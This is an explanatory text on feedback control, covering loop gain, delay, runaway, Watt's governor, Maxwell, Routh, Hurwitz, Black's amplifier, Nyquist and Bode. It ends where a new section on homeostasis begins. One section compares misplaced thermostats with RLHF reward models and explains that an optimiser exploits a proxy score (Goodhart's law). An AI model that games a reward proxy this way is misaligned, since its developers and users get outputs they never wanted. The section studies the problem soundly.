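# Feedback Control and Goal-Seeking in Machines: Regulation, Runaway and Proxy Objectives

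## What a control loop does and how it can fail

Feedback control makes a machine reach or hold some condition by measuring the effects of its actions and using those measurements to adjust what it does next. Room thermostats, toilet tank floats, cruise control in cars and aircraft autopilots all work this way. A machine controlled like this appears to have a goal. If someone opens a window on a cold day, for example, the heating puts out more heat until the room is warm again.

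Such machines can fail in two ways. The correction may be too strong or too late, so that the machine oscillates around its target or runs away from it. Or the machine may reach its target exactly, but the quantity it measures differs from the one its owners care about. Both failures matter for artificial intelligence because developers train AI systems partly through the same kind of loop, scoring their behaviour and adjusting them according to the score.

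### The parts of a loop

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter for engineering students, begins with a house heated by a gas furnace. The occupant chooses a temperature, called the set point. A sensor in the thermostat measures the air temperature, and the thermostat compares this reading with the set point. The difference is called the error. When the room is too cold, the thermostat opens a gas valve and the furnace burns. The furnace and its valve are the actuator, the part of the loop that does the physical work. Heat leaking out through the walls and roof is a disturbance, an outside influence the loop must counter. The furnace shuts off when the reading rises slightly above the set point, then the room cools and the cycle repeats. Because the furnace can only be on or off, the temperature keeps rising and falling slightly around the set point.

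A furnace on a timer has the same actuator but no feedback loop, so it runs for the same hours in a mild week as in a freezing one. Engineers call this open-loop control.

The parts need not be separate devices. *The Engineering of Purpose* gives the example of a toilet tank, where a float rests on the water and a link joins it to the inlet valve. A flush lowers the water, so the float sinks and opens the valve. The incoming water then lifts the float until the valve shuts. The float is the sensor and the valve is the actuator. The comparison is built into the geometry of the link, which sets the water level at which the valve closes; moving the float along the link changes that level. The valve and the water level affect each other in a loop. This is negative feedback, which acts against a deviation and so tends to shrink it.

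How closely a control loop holds its target depends on its gain, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a signal. Pearson's chapter gives the example of a car travelling at 65 mph, assuming that each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and a 1% slope takes away 5. With a fixed throttle, the car climbs the slope at 60 mph. If a controller opens the throttle by 10 degrees for every mph of error, one mph of error produces 10 × 10 = 100 mph of correction, so the loop gain is 100. The slope then slows the car by only 5/101 mph, or about 0.05. Because the throttle opens only in response to an error, the car runs about 0.6 mph below 65 even on the flat, unless the driver sets the target a little high to compensate.

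The calculation behind these figures leaves out the time the car takes to reach its new speed after the throttle moves. Without that delay, more gain looks simply better.

### Gain, delay and the sign of the correction

To put time back in, imagine a room that loses no heat, with a unit that can warm or cool it once a minute. The set point is 20°C and the room is at 12°C, so the error is 8. Each minute the unit changes the temperature by *k* times the error, where *k* is the loop gain. What remains is the old error minus the correction:

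new error = old error − *k* × old error = (1 − *k*) × old error

After *n* minutes the error is therefore 8 × (1 − *k*)ⁿ, so how it changes over time depends on the size and sign of 1 − *k*. The table shows the error each minute for several values of *k*. A negative error means the room is too warm.

| Setting | Start | 1 min | 2 min | 3 min | 4 min | 5 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
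| *k* = 1.5 | 8 | −4 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| *k* = 2.5 | 8 | −12 | 18 | −27 | 40.5 | −60.75 |
| *k* = 0.5, reading one minute old | 8 | 4 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| *k* = 1.5, reading one minute old | 8 | −4 | −16 | −10 | 14 | 29 |
| *k* = −0.5 (positive feedback) | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 60.75 |

At *k* = 0.5 the error halves each minute and the room gradually approaches 20°C. At *k* = 1.5 the unit overcorrects, so the room crosses the set point each minute, but the size of the error still halves each time and the room settles. At *k* = 2.5 each correction is in the right direction but so large that the error grows, and the room goes from 12°C to 32°C, then to 2°C, then to 47°C. At the boundary, *k* = 2, the room swings between 12°C and 28°C indefinitely. The loop is stable when *k* is between 0 and 2, which means that a disturbance dies away. A real heater has a maximum power, so the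 growing swings would level off into hunting, the repeated overshooting of a set point first to one side and then to the other.

Now suppose that the unit works from a reading one minute old:

new error = current error − *k* × previous error

The room had been steady at 12°C, so the first correction is the same as before. At *k* = 1.5 it takes the room to 24°C, 4 degrees too warm. The second correction still uses the old reading of 12°C, so it adds another 12 degrees when the room needs cooling. The swings keep growing, so the delayed reading alone has made a previously safe gain unsafe.

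The limit on *k* has fallen from 2 to 1. If each error is *z* times the one before, the equation becomes *z*² − *z* + *k* = 0. When *k* is above ¼, the two solutions are a pair of complex numbers, which represent an oscillation, and each has size √*k*. The oscillation shrinks only if √*k*, and therefore *k*, is below 1. At *k* = 1 the room cycles endlessly through 20, 28, 28, 20, 12 and 12 degrees. Even at *k* = 0.5, where the room used to warm smoothly, it now overshoots by 2 degrees before it settles.

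Giladi, Nacson and colleagues (2019), in *At Stability's Edge*, show that *k* must stay below 2 sin(π/(4τ + 2)) when the delay is τ steps. This limit is 2 with no delay and 1 with a delay of one step, as above, and falls to about 0.62 with two steps and about 0.15 with ten. Doubling a long delay roughly halves the permitted gain. The researchers derived the rule for neural networks trained by many computers at once, where the network has often changed by the time a correction arrives. Their equation is the same as the one for the room, with the learning rate (the size of each training step) as part of *k*. The corresponding conditions are harder to find for engines and other machinery, whose motion is continuous and involves several quantities at once. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked out some of the first of these conditions.

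The designer therefore has to compromise on gain, because high gain keeps errors small, as in the car, but makes the loop unstable when combined with delay. One way around this is to act before the error appears. A power station's operators know when demand for electricity will rise during the day, so they can raise steam in advance. When nobody can foresee the disturbance, the loop can rely only on its measurements, which are always at least slightly out of date.

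The last row of the table shows positive feedback, which adds to a deviation and so tends to enlarge it. Here *k* is negative, and a room that is too cold gets colder, going from 8°C to 2°C to −7°C. The errors are as large as those at *k* = 2.5, but they stay on one side of the set point. This is runaway, the growth of a deviation until some outside limit stops it. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker howls for this reason. Any single sound fades by itself, so the howl starts only when a trip through microphone, amplifier and loudspeaker returns a sound louder than the one that went in, and it stops growing when the amplifier reaches its maximum output. A toilet tank with positive feedback would respond to being too full by letting in more water. *The Engineering of Purpose* points out that a loop of this kind cannot hold a set point on its own, although a negative-feedback loop built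 around it can sometimes keep it in check.

Some machines are unstable without feedback, and a control loop stabilizes them. A Segway, the two-wheeled upright scooter, falls over when its controller is off.

### Settling on the wrong value

In the earlier example with *k* = 0.5 and no delay, the thermostat could instead be next to the heater, where the air is always 4 degrees warmer than in the rest of the room. When the room is at 12°C, the thermostat reads 16°C, so the measured error is 4 degrees. Over the next three minutes, the error falls to 2, 1 and 0.5 degrees as the room warms to 14, 15 and 15.5°C. The error approaches zero as the room settles at 16°C. The room is then 4 degrees too cold for the people in it, but the loop does not correct this because its only measurement, the thermostat reading, matches the 20°C target.

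Adjusting the gain does not help, because *k* multiplies the measured error, which does not include the missing 4 degrees. At *k* = 1 the room reaches the wrong temperature in one minute. Random errors in the reading do less damage than a constant bias because they roughly cancel over time. They still pass through the loop and make the temperature jitter. *Introduction* on FBSwiki, the web companion to a control textbook, also lists this as a drawback of feedback.

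In Pearson's chapter, a thermostat in a living room with a roaring fireplace leaves someone in the study uncomfortably cold. One of the textbook's authors had new ovens installed against the other side of the thermostat's wall, and froze in the study whenever dinner was baking. The chapter explains that a designer sometimes cannot measure the variable that matters and has to measure a neighbouring one.

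It also passes on a story, told as a joke in favour of automatic control, about a new worker in a nitroglycerin factory who had orders to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. The supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the worker holding the thermometer under the cold tap. The fireplace distorts the thermostat's reading by accident, and by an amount that has nothing to do with what the thermostat does, whereas the worker made the thermometer reading wrong by trying to meet the target. Cooling the thermometer was easier than cooling the nitroglycerin, and either would have satisfied the order as given.

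The two failures also require different checks. A plot of the measured error will show the swings of an unstable loop, but it will look normal if the sensor is misplaced. Finding that fault requires taking a second thermometer into the study.

### From set points to rewards

A thermostat does nothing further once the temperature reaches its set value, but most AI training tries to improve a score that has no such stopping point. An objective here is a quantity that somebody wants as high or as low as possible, and an optimiser is a process that searches for whatever scores highest on a given objective. The true objective is what the people who build or use a system want from it. They can seldom measure that directly, so they give the optimiser a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in. In the cold house, the true objective is comfort in the study and the proxy is the reading on the living-room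 wall.

Reinforcement learning is training in which behaviour that earns a higher numerical reward becomes more frequent. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces it with the example of a thermostat program that learns when to heat a room. At each step the program receives the room temperature and switches the heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 if the room is within 2 degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. Its policy, the rule that turns a temperature into an action, is random at first, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, training strengthens the choices that led to more reward, until the policy is roughly the one an engineer would have written, which turns the heater on below 70°F and off above it. Formally, training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for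 less.

This example has two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop is the thermostat, which measures the room's temperature and switches the heater. The outer loop is the training. Its output is the program's behaviour, its sensor is the reward, and its actuator is the procedure that alters the policy. The learning rate contributes to its gain, which is why the delay rule of Giladi and colleagues applies to neural networks as well as rooms. The outer loop can also settle on a wrong measurement. If the thermometer that decides the reward hangs beside the heater, training will produce a policy that earns full reward by keeping that corner, rather than the whole room, at 70°F.

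A programmer can write a thermostat's reward in one line, but nobody can do that for a good answer to an arbitrary question. People can judge answers, but training a chatbot involves sampling enormous numbers of them, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that human ratings cost too much to collect at that pace. Developers therefore train a reward model, a program that learns to predict how people would rate an output, and use its predictions as the reward in training. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, where "feedback" means people's judgements.

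Lambert describes the usual recipe. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the gap between the scores stands for a probability:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. An answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the model so that the answers people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change them. The scale therefore has no natural zero and no score at which an answer counts as good enough.

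In the simplest version of the method, human raters calibrate the sensor, called the reward model, before the main training begins and then leave the loop. The chatbot produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Two substitutions separate the score from the true objective. First, the raters' choices, made in a controlled setting, stand in for what users will want later, an assumption Lambert treats as central to the method. Second, the score stands in for the raters' choices, though the reward model learned from a limited number of their comparisons.

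An optimiser responds only to the score, and a strong one will find whatever raises it, including answers that the raters never saw and would not have liked. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target. As with the thermostat beside the heater, the training record can show the measured quantity improving steadily, and finding the fault takes a second measurement from outside the loop.

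## 1788–1945: Governors, amplifiers and the mathematics of stability

### The steam-engine governor

A steam engine speeds up when its load falls and slows down when its load rises. In 1788 the engine builder James Watt began to correct this automatically with a centrifugal governor, a pair of heavy balls on hinged arms that the engine spins round a vertical shaft. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage from the arms narrows the steam valve. When it slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

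The idea came from milling. Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, saw a spinning pendulum of this kind at the Albion Mill in London, where it controlled the gap between the millstones, which tend to move apart as they turn faster. According to Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control*, the partners did not try to patent the governor, which Thomas Mead had in effect patented already, but they did try to keep it secret. Copies appeared from 1793. By 1868 there were about 75,000 governors, according to Åström's *Governors and Stability Theory*.

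Watt's governor could not hold an engine at the same speed under every load. A heavier load needs more steam, but the valve opens wider only if the balls hang lower, and they hang lower only if the engine turns more slowly. The engine therefore settles a little below its intended speed. Owners who wanted steadier engines needed governors that moved the valve further for the same change in speed, that is, governors with a higher loop gain.

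Governors improved in this way tended to hunt. Suppose a machine in the workshop stops and the load on the engine falls. The engine gains speed gradually because its flywheel is heavy, and the balls, which also have mass, take time to swing out. By the time the valve has closed far enough, the engine is running too fast. It then slows past the intended speed while the valve is still too far closed, and the sequence repeats in the other direction. As with the room heater, the swings shrink if the correction is gentle and can grow if it is too strong.

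Friction could either reduce a governor's swings or contribute to them. Oil or another thick fluid resists the balls in proportion to their speed, which drains energy from the swings. A linkage that sticks doesn't move until the speed error is large enough to jerk it free, so its correction comes late. Bissell lists this sort of friction among the causes of hunting. Astronomers had the same problem with the governors they used to turn telescopes steadily as the Earth rotated. In 1840 George Biddell Airy, the Astronomer Royal, showed mathematically that such a system could become unstable.

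### Maxwell's condition

James Clerk Maxwell began studying governors because an electrical experiment required a coil to turn at constant speed. He had already used a stability argument to work out the structure of Saturn's rings. A solid, uniform ring would fall onto the planet after the slightest displacement. Since the rings have lasted, he concluded that they consist of many separate bodies, as *James Clerk Maxwell, a precursor of system identification and control science* (2015) recounts.

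Maxwell, in *On Governors*, a paper of 1868, separated regulators that leave a lasting error from regulators that remove it. He called the ones that leave an error moderators. In a moderator, the braking force is proportional to the excess speed. If *P* is the driving force, *R* the load, *V* the normal speed and *F* the strength of the regulator, the engine stops accelerating when the braking force equals *P* − *R*, which happens at

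final speed = *V* + (*P* − *R*) / *F*

If *P* − *R* rises by 20 units and *F* is 10, the speed rises by 2 and stays there. Raising *F* to 40 cuts the lasting error to 0.5, but no finite *F* removes it. Watt's governor was a moderator in this sense.

Maxwell reserved the word "governor" for a machine in which excess speed moves a separate part whose position sets the brake or the valve. While the engine runs too fast, the part keeps moving and the braking keeps increasing. The part can come to rest only when the speed is exactly *V*, so the error goes to zero whatever the load, within the limits of the machine. Engineers now call this integral action because the correction depends on the error added up over time.

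A regulator that removes the error completely can also make the engine unstable. Maxwell observed that a disturbance to a governed machine can grow steadily, die away steadily, oscillate with growing swings, or oscillate with shrinking swings. The room heater in the earlier example shows these behaviours at *k* = −0.5, 0.5, 2.5 and 1.5 respectively. Only the two in which the disturbance shrinks are acceptable. Maxwell noted that inventors generally considered only the smooth response they had designed the machine to produce. Raising the machine's governing power made the disturbance die away faster up to a point, but beyond that it became a violent oscillation that grew until the governor reached the end of its travel. Fleeming Jenkin had built a governor with adjustable power, and as he turned it up, the regulation became quicker until the governor began to "dance" and the main shaft to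 jerk.

To find where the dancing starts, let *x* be how far the engine's shaft has turned ahead of its steady rotation, and *y* how far the moving part of Jenkin's governor has turned from its resting position. *M* is the inertia of the engine and *B* that of the moving part. *F* is the force that each unit of excess speed produces, both as a drag on the engine and as a push on the moving part. *Y* is the viscous resistance to the moving part, and *G* is the braking force for each unit that it turns. Two equations then describe the disturbance:

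*M* d²*x*/d*t*² = −*F* d*x*/d*t* − *Gy*

*B* d*y*/d*t* = *Fx* − *Yy*

Suppose that *x* and *y* both change in proportion to e^(*nt*), which grows if *n* is positive and dies away if *n* is negative. Differentiating then just multiplies by *n*, so the equations become (*Mn*² + *Fn*)*x* = −*Gy* and (*Bn* + *Y*)*y* = *Fx*. Eliminating *x* and *y* gives Maxwell's cubic:

*MBn*³ + (*MY* + *FB*)*n*² + *FYn* + *FG* = 0

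Each solution, or root, describes one component of the disturbance. A complex pair of roots, *p* ± *iq*, again represents an oscillation, whose amplitude changes as e^(*pt*). The machine is therefore stable only if every root has a negative real part.

The sign of the real parts can be found without solving the cubic. Dividing it by *MB* gives *n*³ + *a*₁*n*² + *a*₂*n* + *a*₃ = 0, where *a*₁ = *F*/*M* + *Y*/*B*, *a*₂ = *FY*/*MB* and *a*₃ = *FG*/*MB*. All three are positive, so neither zero nor a positive number can be a root. A cubic always has at least one real root, so call it −*a*, with *a* positive, and factor the cubic as (*n* + *a*)(*n*² + *bn* + *c*). Multiplying this out and comparing terms shows that

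*a*₁*a*₂ − *a*₃ = *b*(*a*² + *a*₂)

The bracket on the right is positive, so *b* has the same sign as *a*₁*a*₂ − *a*₃. The two remaining roots add up to −*b* and their product *c* is positive, so both die away exactly when *b* is positive. The condition for stability is therefore *a*₁*a*₂ > *a*₃, which simplifies to

*G* < *Y* × (*F*/*M* + *Y*/*B*)

With *M* = *B* = *F* = *Y* = 1, the cubic is *n*³ + 2*n*² + *n* + *G* = 0 and the limit on *G* is 2.

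| *G* | Real root | Other two roots | What the oscillation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.75 | −0.12 ± 0.74*i* | Each cycle is about 36% as large as the last |
| 2 | −2 | ±*i* | Every cycle is the same size |
| 3 | −2.17 | 0.09 ± 1.17*i* | Each cycle is about 60% larger than the last |

Maxwell's remedy was to increase *Y* by attaching the moving part to a weight hung in a thick liquid. Doubling *Y* to 2 raises the limit on *G* from 2 to 6. With no viscosity the limit is zero, so the governor would be unstable however gently it acted. If it could have settled, it would have corrected for any turns the shaft had lost or gained as well as restoring its speed, so a clock driven by the engine would again show the right time.

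Maxwell also explained how to measure the quantities in his condition. To find *F*, for example, an experimenter disconnects the brake, holds the moving part still and measures how much the speed changes when the driving force changes. But Maxwell could not fully work out the algebra for more complicated machines. A combination of two governors already in use gave a fifth-degree equation, for which he found two conditions that a stable machine must meet. He could not show that meeting both was enough, and he hoped that mathematicians would take up the problem.

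### Vyshnegradsky, Routh and Hurwitz

Ivan Vyshnegradsky, an engineer in St Petersburg who later became Russia's finance minister, published an analysis of an ordinary steam engine with a centrifugal governor in 1876. His equation was also a cubic, but he rescaled it so that only two numbers mattered:

*n*³ + *xn*² + *yn* + 1 = 0

The same test shows that the engine is stable when *xy* is greater than 1. Vyshnegradsky drew a chart with axes *x* and *y* and marked the regions in which the engine would settle smoothly, settle after oscillating, or become unstable. An engineer could calculate *x* and *y* for a proposed engine and read its behaviour off the chart.

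He also used the condition to give advice about parts. Åström lists four changes that make hunting more likely: heavier balls, less friction in the governor, a lighter flywheel, and a smaller permitted difference between the engine's speeds under light and heavy loads. The last change explains the trouble with "better" governors, because Watt's lasting error helped to keep the engine stable. A designer who reduced it had to add friction or a heavier flywheel to compensate.

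Edward Routh, a celebrated mathematics coach at Cambridge, solved the general problem that had stopped Maxwell. In 1875 the university chose dynamical stability as the subject of its Adams Prize, with Maxwell as one of the examiners, and Routh won. His method works for an equation of any degree. This matters because no general formula exists for the roots of equations above the fourth degree, but stability depends only on the signs of their real parts. Routh arranged the coefficients in rows and calculated each new row from the two above it. The number of sign changes down the first column equals the number of roots that grow. For the cubic with *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, this column is

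1, *a*₁, (*a*₁*a*₂ − *a*₃)/*a*₁, *a*₃

For Maxwell's example at *G* = 3, the column is 1, 2, −0.5, 3. The sign changes twice, so two roots produce growing motions, as in the table. At *G* = 1 the column is 1, 2, 0.5, 1. The sign never changes, so no root produces a growing motion.

In Zurich in 1893, the engineer Aurel Stodola was studying a high-pressure water turbine and arrived at a seventh-degree equation. He took it to the mathematician Adolf Hurwitz, who did not know of Routh's work and devised his own test. Hurwitz arranged the coefficients in a square grid and calculated a series of numbers from it, called determinants, which must all be positive. For the cubic, the determinants are *a*₁, *a*₁*a*₂ − *a*₃ and *a*₃(*a*₁*a*₂ − *a*₃). Enrico Bompiani showed in 1911 that the two tests are equivalent. According to Åström, the French mathematician Charles Hermite had solved the problem in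 the 1850s, unknown to either man.

Most of this mathematics took decades to reach workshops. Maxwell had studied precision instruments and wrote for a small scientific circle, while Stodola published Hurwitz's test in an engineering journal, where designers were more likely to see it. Students at Cambridge did learn the subject. The University of Cambridge's *The Development of Control Engineering in Britain and the Cambridge Contribution* reproduces an 1897 examination paper on machines that includes a question about governors.

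Inventors meanwhile found another way to stop overshooting. An experienced helmsman turning a ship eases the rudder back before the ship reaches its new heading, and Elmer Sperry built an automatic version of this into his autopilots. Nicholas Minorsky, who had studied steering in the Russian navy, set out the theory in 1922. He recommended combining three corrections: one proportional to the error, as in Maxwell's moderators; one that builds up while the error lasts, as in Maxwell's governors; and one that responds to how fast the error is changing. The third acts against the swing while the error is still shrinking, much as the thick liquid did in Jenkin's governor. By the end of the 1930s, manufacturers were selling controllers with all three corrections for industrial plants.

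### Black's amplifier

Telephone engineers came to feedback from a different problem. A voice signal fades along a wire, so a long line needs amplifiers at intervals, and every amplifier distorts the signal slightly. Åström's *The Feedback Amplifier* gives an example in which a single amplifier's gain varies with signal strength by about 1% either side of its average. In a chain of 100 such amplifiers, the variation is about 75%. A coaxial cable across the United States in 1941 needed 600 amplifiers.

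Harold Black of Bell Telephone Laboratories had worked on this for several years when, on 2 August 1927, he thought of a solution on the ferry to work and sketched it on a page of *The New York Times*. He would build an amplifier with far more gain than he needed and feed part of its output back to oppose the input. Let *A* be the gain of the amplifier alone, and β the fraction of the output that returns. The amplifier then receives the input minus β times the output, so

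output = *A* × (input − β × output)

and therefore

output / input = *A* / (1 + *A*β)

With *A* = 10,000 and β = 0.01, the loop gain *A*β is 100, as in the example of the car, and the overall gain is 10,000/101, or 99.0. If ageing halves *A* to 5,000, the overall gain falls by only about 1%, to 5,000/51, or 98.0. Feedback also reduces distortion that arises inside the amplifier by a factor of 1 + *A*β. In exchange, it reduces the amplifier's gain from 10,000 to about 100.

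When *A*β is large, the overall gain is close to 1/β, so it depends almost entirely on the feedback path. If β drifted from 0.01 to 0.005, the gain would nearly double, to 196, and the loop would not correct the change. The feedback path is the loop's sensor, so its errors pass into the output, as a badly placed thermostat's do. Black's arrangement was useful because engineers could get an accurate β from resistors and other simple passive parts, but could not get a steady *A* from vacuum tubes.

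Black (1934), in *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers*, reported that raising the supply voltage from 240 to 260 volts changed a feedback amplifier's gain by less than 0.01 decibels, compared with about 0.7 for a comparable ordinary amplifier. (Decibels are a logarithmic scale, on which 20 decibels multiply the size of a signal by ten and 6 roughly double it.) Feedback also made unwanted frequencies in the output 100 times weaker.

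Patent examiners doubted that Black's feedback amplifier could work. According to the technical papers they cited, such a loop could work only with a loop gain below one, and Black's was over 100. The British office treated the application like one for a perpetual-motion machine. The American patent took more than nine years, and Black's side answered the objections with evidence from 70 amplifiers working in a chain.

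The examiners were thinking of a real problem. A badly designed feedback amplifier "sings", producing a loud tone without any input, like the howling microphone. Black found by experiment that some amplifiers with a large loop gain sang and others did not, and he took the puzzle to his colleague Harry Nyquist.

### Nyquist's criterion

A sine wave that travels once round a loop comes back delayed and with a different amplitude. Engineers measure the delay as an angle, called the phase lag, with 360° for a whole cycle. A lag of 180° turns the wave upside down, which makes negative feedback positive. This happens at some higher frequency in many loops that have negative feedback at low frequencies. In simple cases, the loop oscillates, or "sings", if its gain at that frequency is above one.

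The puzzle was why a loop gain much larger than one did not always cause runaway. If each trip multiplies a signal by −10, its successive contributions seem to be 1, −10, 100, −1,000 and so on, which add up to nothing stable. Nyquist (1932), in *Regeneration Theory*, pointed out that these numbers describe waves that have been present for ever, while a real signal starts at some moment and takes time to build up on every trip. He gave the example of a loop with a single capacitor, whose own response dies away at a rate *a*. If *B* is the strength of the feedback, the *m*th return trip contributes an amount proportional to

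e^(−*at*) × (−*Bt*)^*m* / *m*!

At any given time *t*, the factorial *m*! in the denominator eventually outgrows the power in the numerator, so the later trips have contributed little by then. The series sums to e^(−(*a* + *B*)*t*). More feedback makes the disturbance die away faster, and no value of *B* makes this loop unstable.

Extra stages change the result because each adds lag. With four stages of one capacitor each, every stage lags by 45° at a certain frequency, for a total of 180°. At that frequency the gain is a quarter of its value for a steady signal, so the loop becomes unstable when the steady gain exceeds 4.

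Nyquist's general rule covers loops of any complexity. Let *L*(*i*ω) be the complex number that gives the loop gain and phase at frequency ω, in radians per second, where 2π radians make a full cycle. Disturbances in the closed loop follow e^(*st*), where *s* is a solution of

1 + *L*(*s*) = 0

The loop is unstable if any solution has a positive real part. To find out, an engineer disconnects the loop, measures or calculates *L*(*i*ω) at every frequency and plots the values as a curve, together with its mirror image for negative frequencies. If the disconnected loop is itself stable, the closed loop is stable exactly when the curve does not encircle the point −1. (Nyquist's original diagram used +1, because he included the reversal of the signal in *L*. Hendrik Bode, another Bell researcher, later turned the diagram round.)

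The rule agrees with Maxwell's. His example, *n*³ + 2*n*² + *n* + *G* = 0, is the same as 1 + *L* = 0 with

*L*(*s*) = *G* / [*s*(*s* + 1)²]

The factor 1/*s* is Maxwell's integral action. It makes the gain infinite at zero frequency, so the plot has to go around that point. It also adds 90° of lag at every other frequency, and the two factors of (*s* + 1) bring the total to 180° at ω = 1. The gain there is *G*/2, so the curve passes through −1 when *G* = 2. This is also the frequency of the endless oscillation in the table.

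A designer also wants to know how close a stable loop is to instability. Bode defined two safety margins in *Relations Between Attenuation and Phase in Feedback Amplifier Design*. The gain margin is how much the gain can rise before it reaches one at the frequency where the lag is 180°. The phase margin is the extra lag that would bring the total to 180° at the frequency where the gain is one. At *G* = 1, Maxwell's example has a gain margin of 2, or 6 decibels, and a phase margin of 21°.

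The phase margin shows directly what a delay will do. Suppose that a loop corrects an error at a rate *K* times the error, but acts on a measurement that is *T* seconds old:

*L*(*s*) = *K*e^(−*sT*) / *s*

The delay leaves the size of a wave unchanged and adds a lag of ω*T* radians. The gain, *K*/ω, equals one when ω = *K*. The lag at that frequency is π/2 from the factor 1/*s*, plus *KT* from the delay, and the total must stay below π. The loop is therefore stable only if

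*KT* < π/2, or about 1.57

With a one-second delay, *K* = 1 leaves a phase margin of 33°, *K* = 1.5 leaves only 4°, and *K* = 1.6 is unstable. At the stability limit, the error oscillates with a period of four times the delay. For long delays, Giladi and colleagues' rule for step-by-step corrections gives nearly the same limit.

Raising the gain can sometimes make an unstable loop stable. Nyquist found curves that loop back, which describe systems that are stable at low gain, unstable at a higher gain and stable again at a still higher one. Bode advised against such designs for amplifiers. These amplifiers might oscillate while their tubes warmed up, and again when the tubes aged and lost gain.

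Unlike the tests of Routh and Hurwitz, Nyquist's method needed only measurements of the system, not an equation for it. Åström reports that Bode once counted the order of the differential equations for an amplifier he had designed and got 55. Nyquist's plot also helped engineers see what to change. Engineers at the Swedish company ASEA used to solve the characteristic equation, but if it showed instability they did not know how to alter the controller. After they adopted the plot around 1950, they could see which range of frequencies was critical. In the 1930s hardly anyone had recognized that an amplifier and a mechanical control system were the same kind of loop. The two fields came together only through wartime work on aiming anti-aircraft guns.

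### What feedback cannot do

An obvious way to prevent singing is to keep the loop gain high at the useful frequencies and cut it off sharply just above them, before the lag reaches 180°. Bode showed that this is impossible, because reducing the gain itself creates lag. If the gain falls by 6 decibels for each octave, or doubling of frequency, the lag is 90°. At 12 decibels per octave it is 180°. The exact formula for the lag at a frequency *f*₀ is

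lag = (1/π) ∫ (d*A*/d*u*) ln coth(|*u*|/2) d*u*, taken over all *u*

where *u* is ln(*f*/*f*₀) and *A* is the logarithm of the loss. The lag depends on how steeply the gain falls at every frequency, but mostly on the steepness near *f*₀. This is the smallest lag that a circuit with a given gain can have. A pure delay adds more, and nothing the designer adds can take it away.

A phase margin of 30° limits the fall in loop gain to about 10 decibels per octave. An amplifier with 30 decibels of feedback then needs three octaves to bring its loop gain down to one, and Bode allowed about one more for safety, so its designer has to control the circuit up to 16 times the highest useful frequency. With 60 decibels of feedback the factor is over 100, so an amplifier for signals up to 4 megahertz has to behave predictably beyond 400 megahertz. Stray electrical effects in tubes and wiring make that impossible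 above some frequency, which limits how much feedback an amplifier can have.

In *Network Analysis and Feedback Amplifier Design*, Bode (1945) compared the designer to a tenant farmer who must hand over half the crop. Each circuit property the designer chooses determines a matching one that the designer cannot choose.

Disturbances are subject to a bargain of the same kind. If a disturbance of frequency ω would move the output by one unit without feedback, it moves it by |*S*(*i*ω)| units with feedback, where

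*S* = 1 / (1 + *L*)

A large *L* makes *S* small, which is the purpose of the loop. But errors in the sensor reach the output multiplied by *T* = *L*/(1 + *L*), where *T* now denotes this ratio rather than a delay. As LTH's *Lecture 7 FRTN10 Multivariable Control* (2019) notes, *S* + *T* always equals 1, so no controller can make both small at the same frequency, and a loop that suppresses disturbances almost completely at one frequency also passes on nearly all of the sensor error there.

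Even with a perfect sensor, suppressing disturbances at some frequencies makes the loop amplify them at others. Maxwell's example shows this at two settings of *G*. Values below 1 mean feedback reduces the disturbance, and values above 1 mean feedback makes it worse.

| Frequency ω | \|*S*\| at *G* = 0.5 | \|*S*\| at *G* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 1.84 | 1.72 |
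| 0.8 | 1.58 | 3.27 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 1.08 |

Doubling *G* halves the effect of the slowest disturbances, but the worst amplification rises from about 1.8 to about 3.4. Bode's integral states the exact exchange:

∫ ln |*S*(*i*ω)| dω = 0, from ω = 0 to infinity

The logarithm is negative where the loop suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so on a graph of ln |*S*| against frequency, the areas below and above zero are equal. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing the curve down in one place raises it in another. *Bode’s Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) quotes the control engineer Gunter Stein, who called it "conservation of sensitivity dirt".

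The result holds if the system is linear, which means that doubling every input doubles every response, and stable both with the loop closed and with it disconnected. The loop gain must also fall at high frequencies at least as fast as 1/ω². Chen, in *Principles of feedback design*, gives the corresponding formula for a loop whose gain falls only as 1/ω. The integral is then negative, so the loop can suppress more than it amplifies. Nyquist's loop with one capacitor is an example, and it amplifies no frequency. This seldom helps in real machinery, because motors, moving masses and sensors each make the gain fall faster.

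In practice, a designer cannot keep the amplification small by spreading it over an unlimited range of frequencies. The loop gain has to be close to zero above the frequency where stray effects take over, so |*S*| is close to 1 there and nearly all the amplification occurs below that frequency.

Feedback must amplify disturbances more, on average, when a machine is unstable without it. If disturbances grow as e^(*pt*) with the loop disconnected, the integral equals π*p* instead of zero, and if there are several such growth rates, it equals π times their sum. Suppose *p* is 2 per second and the loop can act only up to 10 radians per second. The average of ln |*S*| over that range is then 2π/10, or about 0.63, which corresponds to amplifying disturbances by a factor of 1.9. If *p* is 4, the factor is 3.5. In either case, if the loop does better than this average at some frequencies, it must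 do worse at others.

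## 1929–1953: Homeostasis and the claim that machines have purposes

### Cannon's account of the body

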